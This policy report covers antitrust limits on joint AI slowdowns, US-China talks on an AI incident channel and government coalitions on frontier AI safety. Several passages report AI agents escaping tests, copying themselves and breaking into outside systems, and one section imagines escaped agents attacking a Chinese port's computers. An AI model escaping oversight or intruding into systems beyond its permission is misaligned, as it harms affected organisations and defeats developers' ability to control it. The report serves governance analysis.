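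A shared test becomes an antitrust problem if companies use it to keep a competitor out. In the 1980s, American makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting to keep plastic conduit out of a widely used fire safety code. In 1988, the Supreme Court refused to shield them from antitrust liability. The largest AI developers would invite the same accusation if they designed a test that open models were bound to fail for reasons unrelated to danger.

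A joint delay is easier to defend if it is a necessary part of another legitimate project. For example, two companies that find the same flaw in shared software might hold back the affected models for two weeks while they repair it together. Delaying models until safety research catches up is harder to defend, because the delay isn't part of such a project and has no obvious end.

AI companies that agree to cap their models' capability are agreeing not to compete on quality. In 1969, American car makers settled a lawsuit in which the government accused them of conspiring to delay the development of pollution controls. AI companies would argue that their cap protects the public, whereas the car makers' alleged agreement harmed it. After the engineers' case, that moral difference may not matter legally.

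### The class action over the September essay

Four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the successor to xAI) on September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei's essay appeared. They want to represent all such subscribers in the United States. Their complaint, filed in a federal court in northern California, alleges that the companies agreed to slow development and that this makes paid subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

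The plaintiffs say most of the coordination happened on September 12, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with the essay. They do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation or for an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, shares the fear that AI could kill everyone, and argues that this is why for-profit companies should not control safety through private agreements.

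The suit's main weakness is its evidence of an agreement. Since a 2007 Supreme Court decision, plaintiffs have had to state facts that suggest a real agreement, not just similar behaviour. The essay proposed talks about a limit, and endorsing that proposal is different from agreeing on a limit. Amodei also asked the government for permission to hold such talks, which suggests he did not think the companies had already reached a deal. Google's position looks especially strong because it seems not to have announced any step to match Anthropic's.

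Harm is also difficult to prove, because the plaintiffs would have to show that the agreement gave them a worse product. OpenAI paused some training that month, but attributed the pause to an agent's escape. Putting a price on features that a company might otherwise have released would be even harder.

The companies cannot rely on having spoken in public, however. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the alleged agreement as public, and public statements can be evidence of collusion. In 2006 the FTC took action against Valassis, a printer of advertising inserts, for using a call with investors to invite its only rival to end a price war. A chief executive who announces "we will slow down if they do" takes a similar risk. The three pacing proposals the industry had discussed by October could also interest the plaintiffs, depending on who discussed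 them and how.

The court had apparently not ruled by early December. Even if it dismisses the case, company lawyers now have a concrete reason to keep their staff out of meetings about pacing.

### The request for an exemption

In the September essay, Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", which would not require officials to take part. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law to start giving others confidence in its safety work. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies later went beyond Amodei's request and approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

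In business, a moat is whatever protects an established company from new competitors, so the administration was accusing the companies of using safety to keep others out. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had already made a similar point, saying as a personal opinion that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations (Godoy, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, 2026). Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to such an exemption.

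Antitrust reformers, who want stricter control of large companies, also oppose the idea. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse", though they accept that properly structured safety talks can go ahead. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, said of the White House accord that self-regulation by big technology companies had been "a proven failure" (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026).

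The argument for an exemption is that fear of competition law stops companies from cooperating. There is some evidence for this. Meserole told Congress that antitrust concerns had kept the Forum's members from discussing how to counter model copying. But the same companies had no exemption when they signed their agreement to share warnings.

Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) wanted guidance from the agencies rather than an exemption. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another said agencies should not weigh lost competition against safety, because they lack the expertise and would soon have to consider every other social goal too. At least one was open to an exemption, arguing that explicit coordination without clear rules would be a slippery slope.

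Agency guidance is probably enough for warnings and common tests, where the law is already favourable and companies mainly need reassurance. It would help much less with a joint cap on capability, because the agencies cannot stop customers from suing. Anyone who thinks such a cap is necessary would have to persuade Congress to allow it or, better, to impose one. A legal limit would also apply to companies that refused to join a private agreement, and it would not let the largest developers decide how much competition they face.

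### What Congress and the agencies had done by December

Congress considered narrower exemptions before Amodei's essay appeared. On July 23, 2026, Senators Jim Banks (Republican) and Adam Schiff (Democrat) announced a bill that would let AI companies share information about threats and coordinate their defences against defined national security risks. Price-fixing and other anticompetitive conduct would remain illegal, according to the Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026). Both senators presented the bill as protection against Chinese theft of American technology, so it would help companies counter model copying but probably not coordinate a slowdown.

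Latta's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, a proposal in the House of Representatives, would also protect companies that exchange information solely to coordinate strategies to reduce AI security risks through delay. This protection is much closer to what a pacing agreement needs.

Senators secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence policy bill earlier in the year, according to Gold (2026) in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. The bill was still pending on November 17, and Congress expected to take it up before the new members arrive in January, Mollenkamp reported in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (2026). No exemption appears to have become law by early December. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

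The agencies seem not to have published guidance on AI safety cooperation either. A senior US official said that enforcers needed to hear more about possible collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. Companies could respond by submitting a specific plan for review.

### Legal routes that already exist

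The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that AI companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). The main routes to such work under US law give companies different degrees of antitrust protection.

| Route | What it protects | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter from the Department of Justice, or FTC advisory opinion | Companies learn whether the agency would object to a planned project | Customers and states can still sue, and the agency can change its mind |
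| Recognised standards body | Courts must apply the rule of reason to the body, and it can limit damages to the actual loss | The companies that take part do not share this protection |
| Registered joint research | The same two protections, for the companies themselves | Agreements to restrict sales or, in most cases, a partner's other research |
| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | Companies have a defence against federal and state antitrust claims | The government must start and supervise it |
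| Joint request for a law | Companies may lobby together | Private agreements made along the way |

A review letter suits a project with a fixed plan, such as a shared test. One of the Chamber's experts stressed the need for "prompt" replies, and a slow reply would be a serious drawback in this industry.

The statute on standards bodies requires openness, a balance of interests and a right of appeal. The body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up would have to meet those conditions, which may be difficult if its three founders control it. Under the 1984 statute on joint research, companies can limit the damages they might owe if they notify both agencies within 90 days of signing their agreement. That statute would suit a shared laboratory for testing safeguards but not a promise to do less research.

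The Defense Production Act offers the strongest protection. The president must first find a possible direct threat to national defence, and the attorney general must find that no less anticompetitive agreement would achieve the same purpose. In 2020 the government used the act to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the Covid-19 pandemic. In principle the act could cover a joint slowdown, but an administration that describes the companies' request as an attempt to shut out competitors is unlikely to grant this protection.

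### Europe and Britain

EU law is at least as strict. The EU treaty's ban on anticompetitive agreements explicitly covers those that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases more thoroughly than the law required, even though they had the technology to do so.

Companies can defend an agreement in the EU if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. Until 2004 they could ask the Commission for an individual exemption, but now they must judge for themselves whether an agreement qualifies. Constantin reports that the only soft safe harbour the Commission has since written for standards among competitors covers sustainability, and that nobody had asked it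 for one on AI pacing. But the Commission treats open and voluntary technical standards favourably in its general guidelines, and it can answer novel questions informally. Its top antitrust enforcer seems to regard competition as a way to reduce AI's risks, nearly the opposite of Amodei's view.

British law has a similar ban and similar conditions for an exception. Ministers can also exclude agreements from the ban for exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy, as they did in 2020 to let supermarkets coordinate food supplies during the pandemic. This power is close to the waiver Amodei wants from the US government, but ministers do not appear to have used it for AI. A British exclusion would not protect companies in American or EU courts.

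### What a project can do now

A project can share information about vulnerabilities, develop open tests, publish research and lobby for a law with fairly low risk of breaking competition law. Organisers should circulate a written agenda, have a competition lawyer at each meeting, and keep prices, launch dates and training plans out of the discussion. Each company should decide alone whether to delay a model, and record its reasons.

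Outside evaluators can reduce the need for rivals to talk directly. An evaluator can examine two companies' confidential plans and publish a judgement on each. It must not pass one company's plans to the other, because a court can find that rivals colluded through a go-between. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it needs to keep what it learns at each company strictly separate.

A project that wants a joint delay should go to a government before asking companies to promise one. It could draft the rule, including the trigger, maximum length and method of checking, and ask a government to impose it. If it prefers a voluntary scheme, it can submit the draft to the Department of Justice before any company agrees to follow it. An unfavourable answer would at least show Congress exactly what an exemption would have to cover.

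## Opening talks between the United States and China

A US law could make every American AI developer slow down, but it would not bind developers in China. No court or regulator has authority over both governments, so the two countries can cooperate only by agreement, and they trust each other very little. Rivals in this position usually start with steps that require little of either side, such as unofficial talks between experts and official talks on one narrow topic. The governments then set up a way to contact each other and agree on what each will do when a message arrives. By early December 2026, the United States and China had held unofficial and official talks on AI and had promised to create a channel for reporting AI incidents, but they had not published a procedure for using it.

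### Talks between experts

Participants in an unofficial dialogue can propose ideas that their governments are not ready to endorse, and the governments can adopt them later or ignore them without embarrassment. The International Dialogues on AI Safety are the best-known series of such meetings on catastrophic risks from AI. Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and the Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first meeting shortly before the Bletchley summit.

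| Meeting | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, England, October 2023 | Register the most capable models, and spend at least a third of AI research budgets on safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Five red lines that no AI system should cross |
| Venice, September 2024 | Agreements between states on emergencies, including incident reporting, and research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Developers should show that a model is safe before releasing it, and states should commit to red lines that others can verify |

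The Beijing red lines are the most specific of these proposals. According to them, no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- act to increase its own power and influence unduly
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross the other lines.

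Even these are hard to apply. In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, agents attacked outside systems on their own but did little economic damage. They crossed the line on cyberattacks if the test is what they were able to do, but probably not if the test is the damage they did. Two governments that want to warn each other about AI incidents have to agree on which test to use.

The signatories in Beijing included Bengio, Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, who have all won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The chief executive of Zhipu AI and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, also signed. Two months later in Seoul, Zhipu promised a safety framework that it never published, so its signature on the red lines is weak evidence of what the company will do.

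The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a separate dialogue since 2019, mainly on military uses of AI. Fu and the retired American general John Allen led its early rounds. The participants compiled a shared glossary of AI terms, which can help prevent officials from signing the same text but understanding it differently. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that scientists and policy experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere had held two unpublicised meetings with Chinese counterparts in Geneva in 2023.

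Several ideas from these dialogues later appeared in official texts. In September 2024 a Chinese standards committee published an AI safety framework that warned of systems copying themselves, seeking power and trying to take control from humans. Two of the Beijing red lines cover similar dangers. The Venice statement called for incident reporting two years before the American government proposed it to China. But researchers everywhere were discussing these ideas, and a more obvious cause of the American proposal is OpenAI's disclosure, two months earlier, of the break-ins by its agents. The dialogues probably contributed most by making the ideas familiar and respectable among Chinese experts who advise their government, though nobody has measured this effect.

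### From Geneva to an incident channel

The first official talks achieved little. President Biden and President Xi had agreed to them in November 2023, and delegations met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The Americans, from the White House and the State Department, complained about China's misuse of AI. The Chinese delegation, led by a foreign ministry official, complained about American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and do not seem to have held a second round.

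The two governments made more progress on a narrower topic. In Lima on November 16, 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Brookings–Tsinghua participants had spent years working on military AI, but the United States had already adopted this policy in 2022 and publicly asked China to match it. The main new element was therefore China's commitment. The understanding includes no verification, and neither country seems likely to let the other inspect its nuclear command system.

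Presidents Trump and Xi revived the AI talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. By then each government was worried about the other's increasingly powerful models, according to AsiaOne's *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (2026). On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng and trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's headquarters in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Bessent presented this as a way to communicate, not a treaty.

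China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). That setting has advantages, since the trade negotiators meet often and report to their presidents, whereas the Geneva delegations met once. But all four principals work mainly on trade and finance, and a breakdown in the trade talks could end the AI talks as well. China has halted talks over an unrelated dispute before. In August 2022, it suspended talks with the United States on subjects including climate change and drugs after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan.

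After Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week, both governments announced an incident channel and a continuing AI dialogue. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The two announcements differ slightly on the timing of the next exchange, which the White House expected "by November 2026" and the Chinese government "in November 2026", according to the extracts in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

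The two sides also use different names for the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The difference is harmless as long as Trump uses the new term to mean AI. It would matter in a written procedure, because hardly any incident would involve superintelligence as researchers define it.

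### Whether the November round took place

By early December, neither government appears to have announced that the November round took place, who attended or what came of it. On October 8, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would take part. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, referred the question to "the competent authorities" without naming them, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. There was still no date on November 17. A week later, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in the Chinese business publication Caixin, still described the next dialogue as set for November.

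Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on November 19, during an hour-long meeting at a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Officials had been negotiating since at least October to make AI cooperation one of the meeting's results, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement on "minimum guardrails", but neither government seems to have published any.

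The military pledge covers more than the Lima understanding, which was only about nuclear weapons, but it is looser because "involved" is a weaker word than "control". An officer who approves 500 targets an hour from an AI-generated list is involved in every decision, but spends only about seven seconds on each. At the end of the month, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

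On the four-level scale of evidence, the US–China talks have therefore produced activity and some commitments, but no publicly known change in behaviour yet. A first test message through the channel would count as a change, whatever its content.

### What the channel still lacks

Bessent said in a speech on November 10 that the channel would carry rapid warnings about serious incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The governments have not said publicly who would staff it, which incidents count as serious or what either side should do after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted. The United States and the Soviet Union took many years to answer similar questions during the Cold War.

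| Question | US–China AI channel | A Cold War answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which incidents count? | "Serious" ones, with no public definition | A 1971 agreement covered unexplained incidents that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and unidentified objects on missile warning systems |
| Who answers? | Not announced | From 1988, centres in both capitals with staff on duty around the clock |
| What follows an alert? | Not announced | Under the 1971 agreement, the country whose weapon was involved had to make it harmless |

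Chinese officials seem to know that the talks have lacked detail. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article by 玉渊谭天, a commentary account of China's state broadcaster, reports that a person close to the Chinese negotiators said the September talks had been too short for details and that the two sides would take up specific problems in November. The article itself recommends that they agree on what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report, how quickly to report them and what information to include. It also raises the question of what should happen to a side that fails to report. These proposals go further than the simple means of communication that Bessent described, and Washington might resist them.

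### A hypothetical alert

Suppose that late on a Saturday night, an American developer's AI agents escape from a test. They copy themselves to rented servers in several countries and begin breaking into the computers that schedule freight at a Chinese port.

A warning depends on the developer noticing first, which may not happen. Engineers at the port could detect the intrusion hours before anyone in California realises that the agents are missing. A channel that carries only warnings would be useless at that point. China would need to be able to ask "Is this yours?" and expect an answer, even if it is "We don't know yet".

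The developer must then tell the US government. California's SB 53 might give it 15 days to report, and the report would go to the state, not to the Treasury or whichever agency runs the channel. In practice, delays can be long. EconoTimes reported in November that an OpenAI model had entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service in June, during internal training and evaluation. OpenAI may have told the Australian authorities much earlier, but a rival government that learned of such an intrusion weeks later would reasonably suspect a cover-up. The US government could fix this weakness on its own by requiring developers to notify a federal duty officer within hours.

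Officials in Washington next have to decide whether the incident is serious enough to report. Lawyers may worry about admitting liability, and intelligence officials about revealing what American agents can do. Without a written threshold, anyone can justify waiting for more facts. A threshold based on what has already happened, such as any uncontrolled system entering a computer in the other country, would be quicker to apply than one based on the eventual damage.

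A hotline helps only if somebody in Beijing answers, and the history of the two countries' military links is discouraging. When an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach a senior official. The two defence ministries set up a direct telephone link in 2008. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the defence ministers. The line was working, but China declined the call. China has sometimes withheld contact to show displeasure, and Chinese strategists have argued that crisis hotlines encourage Americans to take more risks near China's coast, as seat belts might encourage people to drive faster. An AI accident gives China a stronger reason to answer, because the agents at the port will keep going whoever is to blame.

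If Beijing does answer, its officials must decide whether to believe the message. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. Chinese officials might, for example, see a 20 percent chance that the intrusion is deliberate. They might also expect Washington to call it an accident in 90 percent of real accidents, but also in 60 percent of deliberate attacks, as a cover. By Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, the message would lower their estimate of the chance of an attack only from 20 percent to about 14 percent.

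A more useful message would include details that an attacker would rarely reveal, such as the addresses of the agents' servers and a way to shut the agents down. If Chinese officials would expect such details in only 5 percent of deliberate attacks, receiving them would lower their estimate of the chance of an attack to about 1 percent. The content of an alert therefore matters more than the speed of the line. But this is also the information that a developer least wants to give China, so officials would have to decide in advance what they may share.

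The last danger comes during the clean-up. American engineers may want to follow their agents into the port's computers to stop them, which would look like a second intrusion. The port may disconnect its systems and destroy evidence that both sides need. An agreed procedure could forbid the owner of the agents to enter the other country's systems without permission, and require regular updates until both sides declare the incident over. One model for learning from such incidents afterwards is a 1972 agreement under which the American and Soviet navies met every year to review dangerous encounters at sea.

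Most of these failures would occur before anyone used the line or after the first message arrived. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), published by the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit in California, therefore emphasizes a habit of talking before any crisis. Operators of the Washington–Moscow hotline, which opened in 1963, send each other test messages every hour. Officials on the AI channel could do the same, and rehearse a fictional alert once or twice a year.

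### Why each government talks

The United States wants information about Chinese AI systems and protection from them. Bessent said it was very important to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. Before the September talks, American officials wanted to discuss monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026). Former US officials have also argued that such talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). That argument may help win support for the talks in Washington, but Chinese experts will want to share less if Americans openly describe the talks as a way to study China.

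China wants recognition as an equal and a say in global rules. Its foreign ministry describes the dialogue as part of a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", and the UN as the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China has also proposed an international AI cooperation organisation. But Trump told the leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for safety coordination and for keeping AI under human control (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). A bilateral channel suits both sides because neither has to accept the other's view of the UN.

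Some of China's concern appears to be about AI itself. In its November 2026 essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid self-improvement by AI, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

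The essay may help Chinese officials who want to work on loss of control over AI, because they can now cite the party's own journal. It does not prove that China would slow its developers down, since a party journal can describe a danger without any ministry acting on it. Stronger evidence of a change in behaviour would be Chinese regulators requiring developers to test for loss of control and report what they find.

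### Chips

American export controls are the largest obstacle to deeper talks. Chinese officials protested against them at the Geneva meeting. In September 2026 Greer kept controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment out of the discussion, although Beijing has consistently wanted to renegotiate them. Leaving them out probably made the incident channel possible, because the two governments can warn each other about accidents without agreeing on chip sales.

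The controls remained important despite being left out. On November 16, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. The same day, Mao criticised "closed and exclusive" groups when a reporter asked about an American supply-chain accord with nine other countries (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). Analysts expected the new curbs to strain relations, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

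The chip controls would matter far more in talks about the pace of development. China has little reason to accept a limit on AI while the United States is using the controls to lengthen its lead, because a limit could make that lead permanent. Supporters of the controls can reply that the United States could offer to relax them in exchange for a limit. Both arguments can be right at different stages, but the second depends on American officials being willing to relax the controls, which they have so far refused to discuss.

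### The case against the talks

Sceptics can fairly say that the two governments have so far promised only what they would have done anyway, since neither wants a machine to start a war and exchanging telephone numbers requires no concessions. But the talks may still be worth continuing, because a channel for discussing incidents is useful even between governments that concede nothing. If a port were attacked, both would want to know whether it was an accident.

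A more serious objection is that China may break its promises while using the talks to gain time or technical knowledge. People on both sides cite the agreement of September 2015, in which Presidents Obama and Xi promised that their governments would not knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by hacking, and set up a hotline. The security company FireEye found far fewer intrusions by Chinese groups the following year, but the decline had begun in 2014, and American officials later accused China of breaking the agreement. The agreement may have reinforced the decline for a while, but it did not produce lasting change.

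An AI incident channel is less risky than that agreement because it does not limit what American companies may build. If China never uses it, the United States will have lost only some officials' time. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted in EconoTimes, suggests starting with technical information that isn't sensitive, though he expects distrust to make this difficult. An agreement to slow development would be much riskier and needs verification first, because undetected cheating could give one side a decisive lead.

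Some Americans also think that winning the AI race is the better protection. Bessent, who runs the talks, said in November that keeping the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A lead can help stop attacks by foreign models, but it does not protect anyone from American agents that escape, and the best-documented incident of 2026 began at an American company.

For a funder, the cheapest useful project would be to have unofficial experts draft what officials have not. A small group of retired officials and engineers from both countries could write a one-page alert form and a list of ten sample incidents, with a rule for each. They could then rehearse an alert and publish where it broke down. The governments could copy the result without acknowledging the source. Timing matters because the trade truce that helps to keep the two sides talking runs only until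 January 10, 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

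## Building coalitions of willing governments and companies

The talks between Washington and Beijing leave out all other governments, but some of these have started cooperating with willing partners instead of waiting for the two powers to agree. In September 2026, leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission issued the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. In November, nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Declaration on AI Safety and Security. The declaration is more specific than the Call, but neither text contains a deadline, and the United States and China have not signed either one.

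### A few signatures or many

Large groups tend to agree on vague texts because every member can object to every clause. Suppose that each government has a 95 percent chance of accepting a clause and decides independently. The chance that all of them accept it is 63 percent for nine governments, but only about 1 percent for the 86 countries that first signed the New Delhi declaration. For those 86 countries to have a 63 percent chance, each would need to be about 99.5 percent likely to accept the clause, and a clause that popular rarely imposes a burden on anyone. The real difference is smaller because governments influence one another.

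At the Paris summit in February 2025, dozens of countries called for AI to be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy" (DW, 2025). Britain refused to sign that text but signed narrower agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity there, according to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*.

A small coalition can agree on strict rules and still have little effect on a danger if its members account for little of it. If they account for 10 percent and cut their share in half, the total falls by 5 percent. A weak rule that everyone followed would achieve the same reduction if it cut each party's share by only 5 percent. Strict rules may also push development into countries outside the coalition.

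Small groups can grow, though, if they penalize outsiders for not joining. In 1987, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol to cut the use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Members restricted trade in those chemicals with non-members, and eventually every country in the UN joined. But the first signatories already included the United States and other main producers. No AI coalition has started from such a strong position, and none has yet penalized outsiders.

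A gentler method is for a few governments to write the rules and invite others to endorse them. After the G7 produced its Hiroshima code of conduct, Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group in May 2024 with 49 countries and regions. Members support the spirit of the G7's work but take on no specific duties, so the group is better at spreading ideas than at changing behaviour.

### From Evian to Paris

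The G7 was a natural place to start because it is small and includes the United States. On June 17, 2026, its leaders met the heads of AI companies at their summit in Evian, France, and the executives offered to set common standards with governments. *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026), from the Élysée, the French president's office, describes the Paris meeting of November 9 as a continuation of the Evian summit. In Paris, President Emmanuel Macron hosted the leaders of eight other countries, the US treasury secretary, the UN, the OECD and the heads of seven AI companies, many of them by video.

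Brookings had wanted civil society to help write such standards and someone to enforce them. Four research and civil society groups signed the Paris Declaration, but it contains no penalties.

The Call for Control came between the two meetings. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, started it, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). They published it on September 21 with 20 countries and the European Commission. A day later it had 21 countries, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). The leaders said they acted because AI systems had recently got around safeguards and broken into real computer systems. OpenAI's agents had done this. Anthropic found that its models had also compromised three other organisations in July, and models from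 Google and the Chinese developer Moonshot had gone beyond the limits of their tests, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*.

### The two texts, clause by clause

The table compares *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) with the version of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* published by the Government of the Netherlands (2026). Neither text sets a date for any of its promises or names a body that would punish a signatory for breaking them.

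| Subject | Call for Control | Paris Declaration | What an outsider could look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Companies should make testing before release mandatory and admit independent evaluators | Developers support independent evaluation "where appropriate" | Names of evaluators and dates of tests |
| Standards | Governments should develop and coordinate them | Governments, researchers and developers build a common framework | A published framework |
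| Test results | No specific request | All signatories publish non-sensitive findings and create a public repository | A working website with results in one format |
| Shutdown | Nothing | Developers install mechanisms to stop their models, even during training | A drill in front of an outside evaluator |
| Incidents | Governments should share reports of serious ones | All signatories commit to reporting and early warning | A common severity scale and yearly totals |
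| Whistleblowers | Nothing | Governments offer confidential channels | A contact point in each country |
| New institution | UN members should explore creating one | Signatories explore whether "a cooperation mechanism would help" | A written proposal |

The Call consists of requests. In the strictest, the leaders ask companies to develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing". This testing would not be legally mandatory, because companies would be requiring it of themselves and none of the leaders promised to pass a law. The leaders could act on the second request themselves by sharing incident reports with one another. The third, which is the most ambitious idea in either text, is for UN members to "explore" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI crosses a capability threshold. More than 20 countries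 could agree on something so large because they asked only for it to be explored.

The Paris Declaration words some promises more firmly than others. Developers "commit" to disclose what their models can do and which risks they know about, and to install shutdown mechanisms. Governments "commit" to offer whistleblower channels. But developers only "acknowledge" the danger of abliteration, a way of altering a model so that it stops refusing harmful requests, and governments only "recognize the need" for laws that settle who is responsible for large-scale damage.

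Developers promise to support independent evaluators where this is proportionate to the risk and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The second condition weakens the promise, because a company that admits no evaluators could argue that this is its existing practice.

The signatories also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" have established or recognised. These authorities are the closest either text comes to naming an enforcer, but they can enforce only the standards they have. The US government's scheme for testing models before release is voluntary, and Congress has passed no AI safety law. The clause therefore requires little of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft in the US, and in Europe the law already binds them.

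The shutdown promise could matter most in an emergency. An AI agent repeatedly sends a description of its situation to the underlying model, which returns the next step. If the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer can stop the agent by cutting off access to the model, even if the agent has broken into a network on another continent. The developer cannot do this to a copy running on somebody else's computers, and the developers promised to shut down only what is "within their control", which excludes stolen models and open models that people have downloaded. A company could show that its mechanism works by letting an evaluator such as METR order a shutdown without warning and publishing how long the last agent took to stop.

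The whistleblower channels and the public repository are the easiest promises to check. A government can open a channel on its own, and anyone can see whether it exists. The repository needs a host, which the declaration does not name, and each signatory would presumably decide for itself which findings are too sensitive to publish.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the declaration contains no shared limits on risk and that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that it lacks teeth. Leaving limits out at first is reasonable, because joint tests by AI safety institutes produced different scores for the same model, and a shared limit would mean little until the signatories measure risk in the same way. But that makes the lack of a deadline for the common framework harder to excuse. Sixteen companies accepted a deadline in Seoul in 2024, and several published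 their first safety framework just as the deadline arrived.

### Who signed, and who did not

| Signed | Governments |
|---|---|
| Both texts | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Netherlands, Norway |
| Only the Call (first 20 countries) | Australia, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates, and the European Commission |
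| Only the Paris Declaration | France, Japan, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom |
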